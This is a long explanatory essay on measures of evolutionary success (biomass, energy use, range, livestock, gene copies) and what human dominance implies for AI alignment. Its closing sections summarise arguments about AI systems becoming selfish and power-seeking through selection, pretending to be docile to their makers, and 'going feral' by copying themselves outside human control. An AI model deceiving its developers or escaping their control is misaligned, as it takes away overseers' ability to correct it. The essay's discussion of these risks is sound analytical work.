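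Wood accounts for most of the plants' share. Fazan, Song and Kozlowski (2020), in *The Woody Planet*, report about 3.04 trillion trees, or about 380 per person. Their trunks and stems hold about 315 billion tonnes of carbon, over 5,000 times as much as humanity. The LessWrong writer did not find this surprising, because trees compete for light by growing taller, and taller trees are usually heavier. But much of a trunk is dead cells, which help support the leaves and carry water but contain no working genes. A tree's weight is therefore a poor guide to how many copies of its genes exist.

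Trees also include many species, about 60,000 according to Fazan and colleagues. The average tree species therefore has about 5 million tonnes of carbon in its wood, compared with 60 million tonnes for humans. A tree species would need only one part in 5,250 of the world's wood to match humanity, and some of the most common trees very probably have that much. Even so, humans outweigh the average tree species by more than ten to one, which is more impressive than "0.01% of life" suggests.

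Ants raise the same problem, and many people have heard that they weigh as much as humanity. BBC News' *Are all the ants as heavy as all the humans?* quotes the wildlife presenter Chris Packham making this claim on television and traces it to E. O. Wilson. Bert Hölldobler, who wrote several books about ants with Wilson, told the podcast Ask A Biologist that the world's ants have "almost" the same mass as its people.

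Older estimates of the number of ants were unreliable. According to Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, most started from a 1960 estimate of 10¹⁸ insects worldwide, which its author considered accurate only to within a factor of a hundred. Later writers assumed that ants made up 1% or 10% of insects, which gave 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ ants. The first published estimate, of 10¹⁵, came from a 1983 children's book of animal facts. Estimates of the total weight of ants ranged from 5 to 100 million tonnes of carbon, depending on how much carbon researchers assumed an ant contains.

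In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues collected counts that ant researchers had made in the field. They used samples from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter, scaled up the densities separately for each type of habitat, and added corrections for ants in the treetops and workers that stay in the nest. They estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million per person, containing 12.3 million tonnes of carbon. The researchers put that mass at about 20% of human biomass in their article for The Conversation, *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants*.

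Fayle and Klimes think the new estimate of ant numbers is probably too low. Researchers count ants in the treetops by spraying the canopy with insecticide and collecting what falls. At one site, spraying from the ground gave an average of 40 ants per square metre, whereas spraying every layer of the canopy gave 806. Another survey, which included ants living in the soil, found about 1,000 per square metre in tropical forests, while Schultheiss and colleagues had at most 58. However, ant researchers probably prefer to study undisturbed places, which would make the estimate too high.

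To match people, ants would need to weigh five times as much as Schultheiss and colleagues estimated, and a second study makes that unlikely. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate that the insects, mites and other arthropods in the world's soils have a dry weight of about 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about 10% of it. Carbon is about half of an ant's dry weight, so this gives about 10 million tonnes of carbon, close to the 12.3 million that Schultheiss and colleagues found. The old claim that ants weigh as much as people is probably wrong, although better counts could still narrow the gap considerably.

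A more serious problem for the dominance argument is that total weight rises when bodies grow. *The weight of nations* (Walpole, Prieto-Merino and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the world's 4.63 billion adults weighed 287 million tonnes in 2005, an average of 62 kg each. It also calculated that adults would weigh another 58 million tonnes if every country had the same distribution of body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as the United States. That increase equals the weight of 935 million people of average weight and nearly equals that of all the world's wild mammals, but it would involve no additional births or gene copies.

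If every country had Japan's distribution of body mass index, human biomass would fall by 14.6 million tonnes with no change in population. Walpole and colleagues found that a tonne of people was about 12 adults in North America and 17 in Asia, so the same weight represented over 40% more gene copies in Asia.

Height has a similar effect. *The effect of bigger human bodies on the future global calorie requirements* estimates the average weight of each group of adults from height and BMI, using the formula

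average weight = average BMI × (average height² + variance of height)

Heights vary little around the average, so at a constant BMI a rise in average height from 1.60 to 1.70 metres adds about 13% to average weight. Better food and health can produce such a rise within a few generations. They usually also help more children survive, so weight and gene copies often rise together, although only the surviving children add gene copies.

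Changes in average weight are too small to affect the comparison with wild mammals much. They matter more when two totals are close, such as those for people and cattle. Part of any future rise in human biomass could also come from increased body fat.

### Energy, inside and outside the body

Measuring energy instead of weight would correct part of this problem, because a body's energy needs rise more slowly than its weight. Walpole and colleagues used a formula in which a man aged 30 to 44, at rest, burns 873 kilocalories a day plus 11.5 for each kilogram he weighs. A 20% rise in his weight, from 62 to 74.6 kg, raises his resting energy use by only 9%. The extra 58 million tonnes of people in their American scenario would eat only as much as 473 million average adults, about half the number needed to match that weight.

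Energy use also reflects how active a species is, which weight does not. The LessWrong writer worried that ranking by weight favours organisms that stand still, such as trees. But the same energy passes through grass, then an antelope, then a lion, and it is unclear which of them should be credited with it.

The commenter's proposal avoids this by measuring how much energy a species controls. For humans, that includes food, the output of power grids, the fuel in cars and boilers, and perhaps a share of the energy that passes through farm animals. An average adult needs about 2,550 kilocalories of food a day, equivalent to a steady 120 watts. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy used for human transport at about 4,000 gigawatts, a third of humanity's final energy use. That implies about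 12,000 gigawatts for all purposes, or 1,500 watts per person, roughly twelve times what an adult gets from food.

No other single species uses nearly as much energy as people, though plants and algae together still capture several times as much from sunlight. Energy use also reflects a kind of power that weight does not. Trees outweigh people by thousands to one, yet people have reduced the number of trees by about 46% since the start of civilization, according to Fazan and colleagues. The LessWrong writer made a similar point, that humans can burn a forest for energy or simply to clear the land.

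Judging evolutionary success by controlled energy, though, comes close to assuming that humans win, because it mainly measures the use of machines, and only humans build engines. Other species do control some energy outside their bodies, as beavers do when they dam a stream, but hardly any control much more than they eat. The commenter conceded that it makes little sense to say that plants and single-celled organisms control anything.

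Energy use is also weakly linked to the number of gene copies. A new power station raises the energy people control without adding any children. Rich countries use more energy per person than poor ones but generally have lower birth rates.

### The equal fitness paradigm

Some ecologists use energy in a completely different way, and on their measure no species wins. According to their *equal fitness paradigm*, parents of every species pass on about the same amount of energy to surviving offspring for each gram of their own weight. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* gives the equation:

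E = P × G × F × Q

Here P is the mass of young produced each year per gram of parent, G is the generation time in years, F is the fraction of that mass that survives to the next generation, and Q is the energy in a gram of living tissue, about 22.4 kilojoules.

Suppose a small animal produces 10 grams of young a year per gram of its own weight, has a generation time of one year, and loses 90% of its young. Multiplying production (P), generation time (G) and the fraction of young that survive (F) gives 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1. A large animal might produce only 0.1 grams a year per gram of its own weight, but have a generation time of 20 years and lose only half its young, which gives 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1. Both animals pass on one gram, or 22.4 kilojoules, for every gram of parent.

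Measured by energy, humans would score nearly the same as a species whose numbers never changed, even during the 10,000 years of population growth that made them so numerous and dominant among mammals. If body size stayed constant, their average increase of 1.9% per generation corresponds to 22.8 kilojoules per gram instead of 22.4.

Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, argues that the constant, 22.4 kilojoules of surviving young per gram of parent, is much less interesting than it looks. In a population of steady size, each parent leaves one surviving replacement on average. That amounts to one gram of surviving young per gram of parent, and 22.4 kilojoules is the energy in that gram. This objection seems decisive against using the figure to rank species, since any species with a stable population would score the same by definition.

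Glazier also objects that the measure ignores how quickly animals reproduce. Imagine a deer and a deer mouse that each leave 1.5 surviving daughters per mother, with generations of four years and six months. After four years, the deer population has grown by half, whereas the mouse population has gone through eight generations and is almost 26 times its original size. Biologists capture this with the intrinsic rate of increase,

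r = ln R₀ ÷ G

where R₀ is the average number of daughters per mother over a lifetime. In this example r is about 0.10 a year for the deer and 0.81 for the mouse. Humans, with generations of 25 years or so, would rank near the bottom of the mammals on their capacity for rapid growth.

The equality may not hold even approximately. Glazier reanalysed data on 361 bird and 209 mammal species and found that the lifetime production of surviving young per gram of parent fell as body size rose. A mammal ten times as heavy as another produced about 19% less per gram on average. Species of similar size also differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Supporters of the paradigm attribute the scatter to errors in the data and to secondary factors, and say the equality applies only to populations in a steady state. Glazier replies that most populations fluctuate, often widely.

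The objection most relevant to the dominance argument is that the measure leaves out population size and range. Glazier considers abundant, widespread species fitter, at the species level, than rare, restricted ones because they are less likely to die out and may also produce new species more often. This gives Cannell some support from a biologist. But Glazier counts numbers and range because of their effect on survival, so it matters which of them has that effect.

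### Weight in motion

*Biomass movement* is another measure that combines weight and activity. Rosenberg and colleagues define it as a group's total weight multiplied by the distance its members travel in a year. For people, they include walking, cycling and every form of transport, but they count only the weight of the passengers. Human biomass movement is about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, compared with about 30 billion for wild land mammals other than bats. It is about 40 times that of wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods combined.

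Estimates of wild animals' movement are rough because researchers have tracked only a small fraction of species. The uncertainty is about threefold for land animals. Even if wild land animals together move about 700 billion tonne-kilometres, the upper bound, people move more than five times as much. Human walking alone, at about 600 billion tonne-kilometres, probably exceeds the wild land animals' total.

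The ranking is different at sea, where fish and other marine animals account for about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres of movement a year. That is more than seven times the human total, even though fishing and whaling have reduced the marine figure by about 60% since 1850. Fish also use about as much energy for swimming as people use for all their transport.

Human biomass movement has increased about 40-fold since 1850. The population grew a little more than sixfold, so the average person's contribution must have grown about sixfold too, mostly because of engines. Roughly 65% of human biomass movement today takes place in cars and on motorcycles, and another 10% in aeroplanes. High-income countries have 16% of the world's people but account for about 30% of the movement. This yardstick is useful for showing how much people now move compared with other animals, but it rises when people travel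 more as well as when they have more children.

### Why a wide range protects a species

Range has no direct connection with gene copies, but it is the best-supported predictor of survival. If a drought or disease has a 20% chance of wiping out a species in any one region, a species living in only one region has a 20% chance of extinction. If it lives in five regions and the disasters strike independently, the chance of losing all five populations is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Survivors can also recolonize regions where the species has died out.

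The pattern may also arise because a species that can live in many environments usually spreads farther, and its flexibility may help protect it. *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera* (Heim and Peters, 2011) reports that the variety of environments a genus (a group of closely related species) used within one region predicted both how far it spread and how long it lasted. Long survival could also cause wide range, since a genus that lasts longer has more time to spread. To reduce this problem, palaeontologists often measure range at one time and then look at which groups survived the next interval.

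Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, compared geographic range with survival in seafloor invertebrates over about 500 million years. In most periods, widespread genera were significantly more likely to survive. The association remained after the researchers accounted for each genus's abundance and number of species. In one set of fossil data, each additional province a group occupied (a region with a distinctive mix of species) halved its odds of extinction. If a group in one province had a 50% chance of dying out, a group in four provinces would have an 11% chance.

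Newer work supports the importance of range. Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship*, studied 1,215 genera of marine animals, including mammals, over the past 23 million years. Genera that had lost more of their range were at greater risk of extinction, but this effect largely disappeared among genera with ranges of the same size. So how much range a genus still had seems to matter more than how much it had lost, although the best predictions used both.

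The evidence that abundance lowers extinction risk is much weaker. Harnik and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity*, compared several ways of being rare across 500 million years of marine fossils. Range had the largest effect on extinction risk, followed by variety of habitats, and local abundance had little effect. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* reached a similar conclusion for marine plankton.

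These results weaken the case for judging a species' prospects by headcount or weight, but they don't rule it out. Local abundance means how common a group was where it lived. The group's worldwide numbers also depend on how many places it lived in, so range already captures part of the effect of total population. Almost all of this evidence also concerns marine genera, whereas humans are a single species of land mammal.

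A wide range helps less when a disaster affects the whole world at once. In the earlier example, if one drought struck all five regions together, the chance of extinction would be 20% again. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) reports that differences in range mattered much less in mass extinctions than at other times, while traits such as an animal's ability to get oxygen sometimes mattered more.

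A wide range can still offer some protection during a mass extinction. According to *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, widespread genera of clams, snails and other molluscs still survived these events more often than restricted ones, though by a smaller margin than usual. Jablonski likewise found a strong geographic component to survival in major extinctions in *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity*, which includes an analysis of the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs. The range of a whole group of related species seems to help in such events, regardless of how widespread the individual species are. Humans are widespread, but they are the last surviving species of their genus.

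A wide range does not guarantee a species' survival. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, spread from Africa across much of Asia, far beyond the territory of any earlier human relative, and lasted for nearly two million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and would have to survive for more than another 1.5 million to last as long. Desmond and Ramsey point out that *Homo erectus* was more successful than modern humans by some measures. However, modern humans have children at much shorter intervals and live at much higher densities, so their numbers and total weight are far greater.

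One extinct species is not enough to show how well a wide range protects against extinction, and *Homo erectus* may have left descendants. Many researchers think that some of its populations, or their close relatives, were ancestors of later humans. If so, copies of many of its genes survive in people today, and we would reach a very different conclusion about its success by counting gene copies than by measuring how long the species lasted.

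### Whether mammals are a fair comparison

All these rankings also depend on which organisms are compared. In the 2018 census, humans were about 36% of mammals by weight, 2.5% of animals and 0.01% of all life. Humans look dominant by weight in only the first of these groups, and wild mammals make up only about 0.3% of animal biomass. Fish alone weigh about eleven times as much as people.

Comparing one species with a whole group is unfair. There are thousands of species of fish and, by Hölldobler's estimate, about 20,000 of ants. If all the world's ants hold 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, the average ant species has about 600 tonnes, and humans outweigh it by roughly 100,000 to one. Few single species of wild animal could rival humans by weight. Antarctic krill, a small shrimp-like animal, comes close. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that it holds about 50 million tonnes of carbon, against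 60 million for humans.

Comparing humans with other mammals therefore overstates human success if readers conclude that people and livestock dominate animal life in general, but the comparison is reasonable for other purposes. Wild mammals need many of the same kinds of food and land as people and their livestock, and biologists have counted them better than insects or fish. Cannell also needs to compare similar animals, because he wants to know what happened when one of them became much more intelligent. He would learn little about that from comparing people with bacteria, which differ from people in almost every other way too.

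Another commenter on the 2024 post proposed comparing humans with their own past. The commenter argued that humans and ocean plankton are not competing for the same thing, but that people today can be called winners because their way of life has turned out much better than their population 200,000 years ago would have suggested. This avoids choosing among species, but the answer still depends on the yardstick. Measured by range, most of the success came before farming began, when people had already reached every continent except Antarctica. Measured by numbers, nearly all of it came after farming began, and measured by biomass movement, nearly all of it has come since 1850.

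## Whether livestock belong in the human total

The 95% figure also depends on counting domesticated animals together with people, who make up only 36% of the world's mammals by weight. Our World in Data attributes another 38% to cattle, 6% to buffalo, 4% to sheep, and 3% each to pigs and goats. Horses, donkeys, dogs and other domesticated animals make up the remaining 5 percentage points. That comes to about 80 kg of livestock per person, while the average person weighs 50 kg.

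| What is compared | Share by weight |
|---|---|
| People and domesticated animals, out of all mammals | 95% |
| People alone, out of all mammals | 36% |
| People alone, out of people and wild mammals | 87% |
| People alone, out of people and wild land mammals | 95% |

The last two rows leave livestock out of both sides, and people still outweigh wild mammals by a wide margin. They also outweigh the fin whale, the wild species with the greatest total mass, by nearly fifty to one. But when livestock are counted separately from humans, cattle outweigh people and rank first among mammal species.

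### Cattle against people

The Weizmann Institute's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023), which announced the latest census, gives 420 million tonnes of cattle and 390 million tonnes of people. The gap is too small to be sure that cattle outweigh people, because the two totals would be about equal if the average person weighed 54 kg instead of the assumed 50. The counts also come from different years, 2018 for cattle and 2021 for people.

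FAO, the UN's food and farming agency, estimates that there were nearly 1.6 billion cattle in 2024, 8.7% more than in 2015, according to Leatherbiz's *EU reports fall in cattle herd as global figures grow* (2026). The estimate relies on third-party figures for India, which has one of the world's largest herds. According to Our World in Data, FAO also counts yaks, gaur and banteng, which are close relatives of cattle, but not buffalo.

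There were about 8.2 billion people in 2024, about five for every head of cattle. The 2018 figures imply that cattle weigh roughly 280 kg on average, calves included. At that weight, the 2024 herd totals about 440 million tonnes, against 410 million tonnes of people, so cattle still outweigh people by about 8%. The two totals would be equal if cattle averaged 256 kg.

### Livestock as a human resource

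The case for adding livestock to the human total is that people control them and get most of the benefit, which makes livestock a form of human wealth. Farmers decide what the animals eat, where they live, which of them breed and when they die. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts world production in 2024 at 374 million tonnes of meat, 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs. That is about 46 kg of meat and 120 kg of milk per person. A herd is also a store of food that can feed a family after a bad harvest.

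Biologists have a precedent for looking beyond the body. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that a beaver's dam is as much an effect of the beaver's genes as its teeth are. The dam contains no beaver genes, but it helps the beaver survive, so selection can favour genes for building it. The comparison with livestock is loose because herding is mostly learned, but cattle also help people survive.

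However, biologists don't count dams in the biomass of beavers, or the fungus that leafcutter ants grow for food in the biomass of the ants. If a resource makes a species more successful, the benefit should appear in the number of surviving offspring. The eight billion people alive today already include those kept alive by meat and milk, so adding cattle to the total counts the same benefit twice.

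The resource argument also applies to crops, which are food that people control. The world harvested 3.1 billion tonnes of cereals in 2024, about five times the weight of all livestock, and they are left out only because the measure is limited to mammals. More livestock can also mean less food for people, since farmers feed roughly a third of the world's cereals to animals. Grazing animals are more likely to add to the food supply where they live on land that is too dry or steep for crops.

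The boundary between wild and human-supported animals is also blurred. According to the Weizmann Institute, white-tailed deer and wild boar rank high among wild mammals partly because of human activity, and in some areas people regard them as pests.

The strongest objection to counting livestock is that cattle inherit no genes from people, so more cattle do not mean more copies of human genes. Combining people and livestock makes sense for measuring how much land and food humans have taken from wildlife, which is what conservationists usually want to know. But Cannell measures evolutionary success by gene copies, and by that measure only the 36% made up of people counts.

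### Cattle and the aurochs

If cattle are not part of human success, they may be successful in their own right. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, once lived across Europe, North Africa and much of Asia. The last known one died in a Polish forest in 1627. Yet its living descendants number 1.6 billion in FAO's count, which includes a small number of yaks and other relatives. Bollongino and colleagues (2012) estimated from ancient and modern DNA that the humpless cattle common in Europe descend from only about 80 female aurochs, which people tamed in the Near East some 10,500 years ago. The humped cattle of South Asia come mainly from a separate domestication.

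Cattle do well even by relative frequency, the measure that TekhneMakre used against Cannell. Unlike people and chimpanzees, cattle and aurochs were close enough to interbreed, so it makes sense to ask which of their gene variants became more common. Gene variants that made an animal calm around people must have been a small minority when herding began. After the last aurochs died, the variants that herders favoured no longer competed with those in a wild population.

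Humans control that competition, though. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy paper on evolution and AI, Boudry and Friederich say the most common test of whether an animal population is domesticated is whether people decide which animals breed. By this test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

Modern dairy farming shows how far such control can go. Breeders used semen from Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, an American Holstein bull born in 1962, to produce about 16,000 daughters because his daughters gave a lot of milk. He also carried a mutation that kills calves before birth if they inherit it from both parents. Adams and colleagues (2016) estimated that the mutation had caused about half a million miscarriages worldwide. It spread because animals with one copy were healthy and farmers wanted the bull's other genes.

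The size of the cattle herd depends on people too. Leatherbiz reports that the European Union's herd shrank by 9.7% in the ten years to 2025, while the world's herd grew. The European herd shrank because farmers kept fewer cattle, not because the cattle had become worse at surviving or breeding.

### Chickens and the red junglefowl

Chickens descend mainly from the red junglefowl of South and Southeast Asia, with some genes from the grey and Sri Lankan junglefowl, as Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals* notes. Unlike the aurochs, the red junglefowl still exists. Peters and colleagues (2022) reassessed supposed early chicken bones from hundreds of sites and found that the oldest clear case of domestic chickens came from central Thailand and was about 3,500 years old.

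According to FAO statistics, about 27 billion chickens are alive at any time, or more than three per person. That may be too high. Farmers slaughter about 76 billion chickens a year for meat. If these birds live for 45 days on average, about 9 billion are alive at once. The world's laying hens add perhaps 8 billion more, and slow-growing village birds would account for some of the remaining difference. On either figure, chickens outnumber people at least two to one, but all the world's poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes, less than a tenth as much as humanity. Cattle, by contrast, weigh more than people in total, although there are fewer of them.

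Poultry also outweigh wild birds, though it is unclear by how much. According to Our World in Data, Bar-On and colleagues estimated the weight of wild birds in two ways. They multiplied an estimated 300 billion birds by an average of 80 grams, which gave 24 million tonnes, and they extrapolated from the body weights and densities of about 900 species, which gave 5 million. They then took the geometric mean, √(24 × 5), or about 11 million tonnes. Depending on the method, wild birds could make up anywhere from 14% to 44% of the combined weight of poultry and wild birds. No plausible change of method would alter the corresponding share for mammals nearly as much.

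A count of living chickens is a strange measure of reproductive success, because almost none of them reproduce. Meat chickens are slaughtered at about six weeks, months before they could breed, and commercial laying hens lay unfertilized eggs. Breeding companies keep much smaller flocks to produce the next generation. In this respect, most farmed chickens are like worker ants, which carry copies of the colony's genes but pass none on directly. If the companies replaced one breeding line with another, the billions of birds carrying the old line's genes would be gone within a couple of years.

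### Whether the animals gained

*The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), by the journalist Stephen Budiansky, makes the best-known case that domestication was good for the animals. Budiansky argued that some wolves, sheep and cattle were adaptable enough to live near human settlements, where they found food and protection from predators, and that those that tolerated people left more young. In his view, people did not simply capture and enslave wild animals. His subtitle calls this a choice, but he meant that natural selection favored domestication, not that individual animals chose it. His evidence is that domesticated animals have since fared better than their wild relatives. There are now at least 700 million dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, and cattle thrive while the aurochs is extinct.

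The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts most of these facts in *Sapiens* (2014) but rejects the conclusion. He grants that chickens, cattle, pigs and sheep benefited greatly from farming if success means copies of DNA. But he thinks a wild rhinoceros close to extinction is probably more content than a calf that spends its short life in a small box. One of the main lessons of the agricultural revolution, in his view, is that a species can grow in number while its members suffer.

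Harari applies the lesson to people too. Slow Boring reports that most scholars think the switch to farming lowered human living standards while greatly increasing the number of humans. People kept farming anyway, perhaps because larger groups displaced smaller ones, even if the smaller groups ate better.

Evidence from chicken breeding supports Harari's argument. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same diet. At eight weeks the older breed weighed 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. Such fast growth harms the birds. Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 meat chickens on British farms at about 40 days old and found that more than a quarter walked poorly and about 3% could hardly walk.

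Harari's argument is weaker for cattle that spend their lives on pasture, and it is easy to overrate life in the wild. A wild hen may hatch dozens of chicks over several years, but in a stable population only two of them, on average, survive to replace their parents. Budiansky judges benefit by the survival of a lineage, while Harari judges it by the experience of an animal. Both can be right if each applies his measure only to his own question. But Budiansky's account cannot support the idea of a continuing bargain, because a meat chicken can't leave, as the first animals to live near people could.

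### Domestication as a model for AI

Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that companies competing to build AI will set off natural selection among AI systems. He expects that systems will vary, developers will copy some more than others, and the copies will resemble the originals, which would meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish and power-seeking AI.

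Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. The traits that selection produces depend on who or what selects. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

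Boudry and Friederich consider it technically correct but misleading to say that the genes of cocker spaniels are the real winners, manipulating breeders into copying them by giving the dogs floppy ears that people find cute. The breeders' preferences already explain the ears. Likewise, the demand for beef and milk explains the 420 million tonnes of cattle better than the success of cattle genes does, although one can describe it that way too.

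Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated means safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. Breeders also don't always understand what they are making. Before modern genetics, they worked by trial and error, and some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Deep learning systems are similarly opaque to their makers. Another objection is that an AI system could pretend to be docile if it knew how its makers were selecting. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out selfish aims arising in some other way.

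If AI systems began to copy themselves without human control, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed freely. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

The paper also uses the older 96% figure for people and livestock in two ways. It first cites the figure as a sign of how human intelligence has come to dominate other species. It later describes the evolution of this 96% as partly under human control, because breeding has replaced blind selection in livestock, while medicine and lower birth rates have weakened blind selection in people. Combining people with livestock suits the first use better. Breeders closely control most livestock, but nobody breeds people, and lower death and birth rates do not give anyone control over which genes spread.

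### The Darwinian honeymoon

*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, uses the history of chickens to caution against treating the last two centuries of rising human population and living standards as grounds for optimism. Chickens once had similar grounds, since domestication multiplied their numbers and people fed them and protected them from predators. Then vaccines, antibiotics, synthetic vitamin D and mechanized processing made it possible to keep millions of birds indoors, and farmers no longer needed to give them a tolerable life.

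The author thinks this pattern is general. A competitive process first grows by using some kind of creature and satisfying its preferences, because nothing better is available. This good early period is the "honeymoon". As the process becomes more efficient, better alternatives emerge and the creature's interests stop mattering.

A footnote says that a language model supplied all the essay's facts and that another copy of the model checked them. Some of them hold up better than others:

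| Claim in the essay | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| People domesticated chickens about 7,000 years ago | The oldest clear bones are about half that age |
| Chickens rose from tens of millions of wild birds to about a billion by 1700, a hundredfold increase | No census exists for either date, and the increase is a hundredfold only if there were just 10 million wild birds |
| Meat chickens reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, and many cannot walk | The age is right; in the British study a quarter walked poorly, but only about 3% could hardly walk |
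| Laying hens spend their whole lives in battery cages | Many still do, but the European Union banned bare battery cages in 2012 |

The errors do not affect the main point, since it is well established that chickens became far more numerous and that intensive farming harms them. Readers on LessWrong raised more serious objections. One argued that population has nothing to do with well-being, and that chickens were never doing well because their comfort always depended on an owner who didn't care about them. This reader thought doing well requires both a good life now and security for the future. Another objected to the essay's line that "the world optimized itself", arguing that people chose to breed for meat and low cost and could choose differently.

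The chicken example also fits the theory imperfectly, because the theory predicts that something better will displace the creature, and nothing has displaced chickens. Their numbers kept rising as their lives got worse. Working horses are a better example. Industrial growth increased the demand for them for a century, and around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. By 1960, tractors and lorries had reduced the number to about 3 million.

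In replies to readers, the author stresses that the essay makes a point about evidence and does not predict that people will share the chickens' fate. For example, someone might think that a good and a bad long-run future are equally likely, and that progress so far was certain to happen if the future is good. If progress was only 50% likely on the way to a bad future, seeing it raises the chance of a good one from 50% to 67%. If it was 90% likely even on the way to a bad future, as the honeymoon theory suggests, the chance rises only to 53%, and past growth is a weak reason for optimism.

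The author also gives the main counterargument, that people are far more powerful and capable than chickens ever were, and that people controlled the chickens' lives. One reader made a similar point, that humans tend to solve problems in the interests of humans. The author agrees that growing human power is better grounds for optimism than growing comfort, but thinks that even a species about to lose its position would have been powerful until then.

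The difference in power is a good reason not to expect people to end up like farm animals. Domesticated animals make up 59% of mammal biomass. They add nothing to the number of human gene copies, but they show that one species can be extremely abundant while another decides how it lives. Abundance alone therefore cannot establish that a species controls its future. The case for human control has to rest on what people can do, such as breeding cattle.

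## Whether dominance is evidence about motives

Humans do extremely well if evolutionary success is measured by the number of people, without counting livestock. Even if that measure is fair, Cannell's argument still needs a step from eight billion people to a conclusion about what those people want. A species might become numerous because its members' motives serve reproduction, or because its members are very good at getting whatever they want and more of their children survive as a side effect.

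### Four claims about training and wanting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought people arguing over the essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* were mixing up several claims, and he separated four of them in a comment on it. Each concerns a learning algorithm that rewards some result, X, which in human evolution is genetic fitness.

1. The trained system will not necessarily want X.
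2. The trained system cannot possibly want X.
3. If nobody takes special precautions, there is some probability that the system will fail catastrophically to achieve X. Byrnes left the number blank.
4. A system that wants something closely correlated with X will end up producing a lot of X.

Byrnes thinks nearly everyone accepts claim 1 and rejects claim 2. An example of claim 1 is someone who understands genetic fitness and knows that donating sperm or eggs would raise theirs, but doesn't donate. Anyone who deliberately maximizes their own fitness would refute claim 2, and at least one of the world's eight billion people almost certainly does so.

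Neither example depends on how many people there are. In the 2024 LessWrong thread about evolution's "winners", the original poster suggested that humans need to be winners in some sense, because otherwise other species might be better evidence of how hard alignment is. A commenter disagreed, citing a stronger version of claim 1, in which the system fully understands X and knows that training for X produced it. Humans are the only known example of such a system failing to want X, and they would still be an example if there were only a thousand of them. The poster's concern is reasonable if someone uses the human case to estimate how often training goes wrong, but one case is enough to show that training can go wrong.

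Cannell disputes even the example behind claim 1. He thinks people have always wanted reproductive success, and he imagines an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin. Biologists introduced the concept of inclusive genetic fitness only in 1964, but Cannell considers it pedantic to demand that the Sumerian have the modern concept. That seems fair. However, Byrnes pointed out that the success of one's kin is not quite the same as genetic fitness. The Sumerian example supports optimism only if wanting something close to X is good enough, which is claim 4.

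Byrnes thinks claim 4 is sometimes true and sometimes badly wrong, depending on the two goals and the learning algorithm. His reason is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes hard for the measure, as the taste for sugar did once people could make junk food. The more a system can change its surroundings, the more likely it is to reach conditions where the two goals conflict.

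Human dominance could in principle help to estimate the probability left blank in claim 3. Byrnes believed that Soares would put this probability at 90% or so for advanced AI. Byrnes's own guess was about 50% for the kind of algorithm he expects developers to use, and he refused to give a figure for learning algorithms in general. He agreed that humans have avoided catastrophic failure so far, but gave this little weight because developers adjust an AI model every second or so during training, while natural selection makes one small adjustment per generation. He thinks a brain's learning within one lifetime is a much closer parallel to AI training. Cannell instead compares the evolution of brains with the development of AI by the whole technology industry, in which successful designs spread and others disappear.

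### How high to set the bar

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as failure. Cannell counts any outcome well short of extinction as at least a partial success. His opponents compare what people achieve with what they could achieve if they aimed at fitness. Katja Grace argues against this complaint in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She summarizes it as the claim that people who cared about spreading their genes would use modern wealth to raise families of fifty, instead of spending it on pampered dogs and fine sitting rooms.

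Sperm donors can have far more than the usual two or three children. *Ethical sperm donation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a man known as "Derek" who fathered about 496 children in England after the Second World War, when men were scarce. Another Englishman claimed 800 by 2016, and Ed Houben, a private donor, estimated his total at about 136. The figures for private donors are mostly self-reported.

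| Comparison | Human result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 billion people are alive | Clear success |
| Other great apes | Tens of thousands of people per chimpanzee | Clear success |
| The most prolific sperm donors | A man with 2 children has 0.4% as many as a donor with 500 | Far below the maximum |
| The most people the Earth could support | 8 billion out of an unknown maximum | Unclear |

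Cannell and his opponents can accept every row of this table. They disagree about which row matters.

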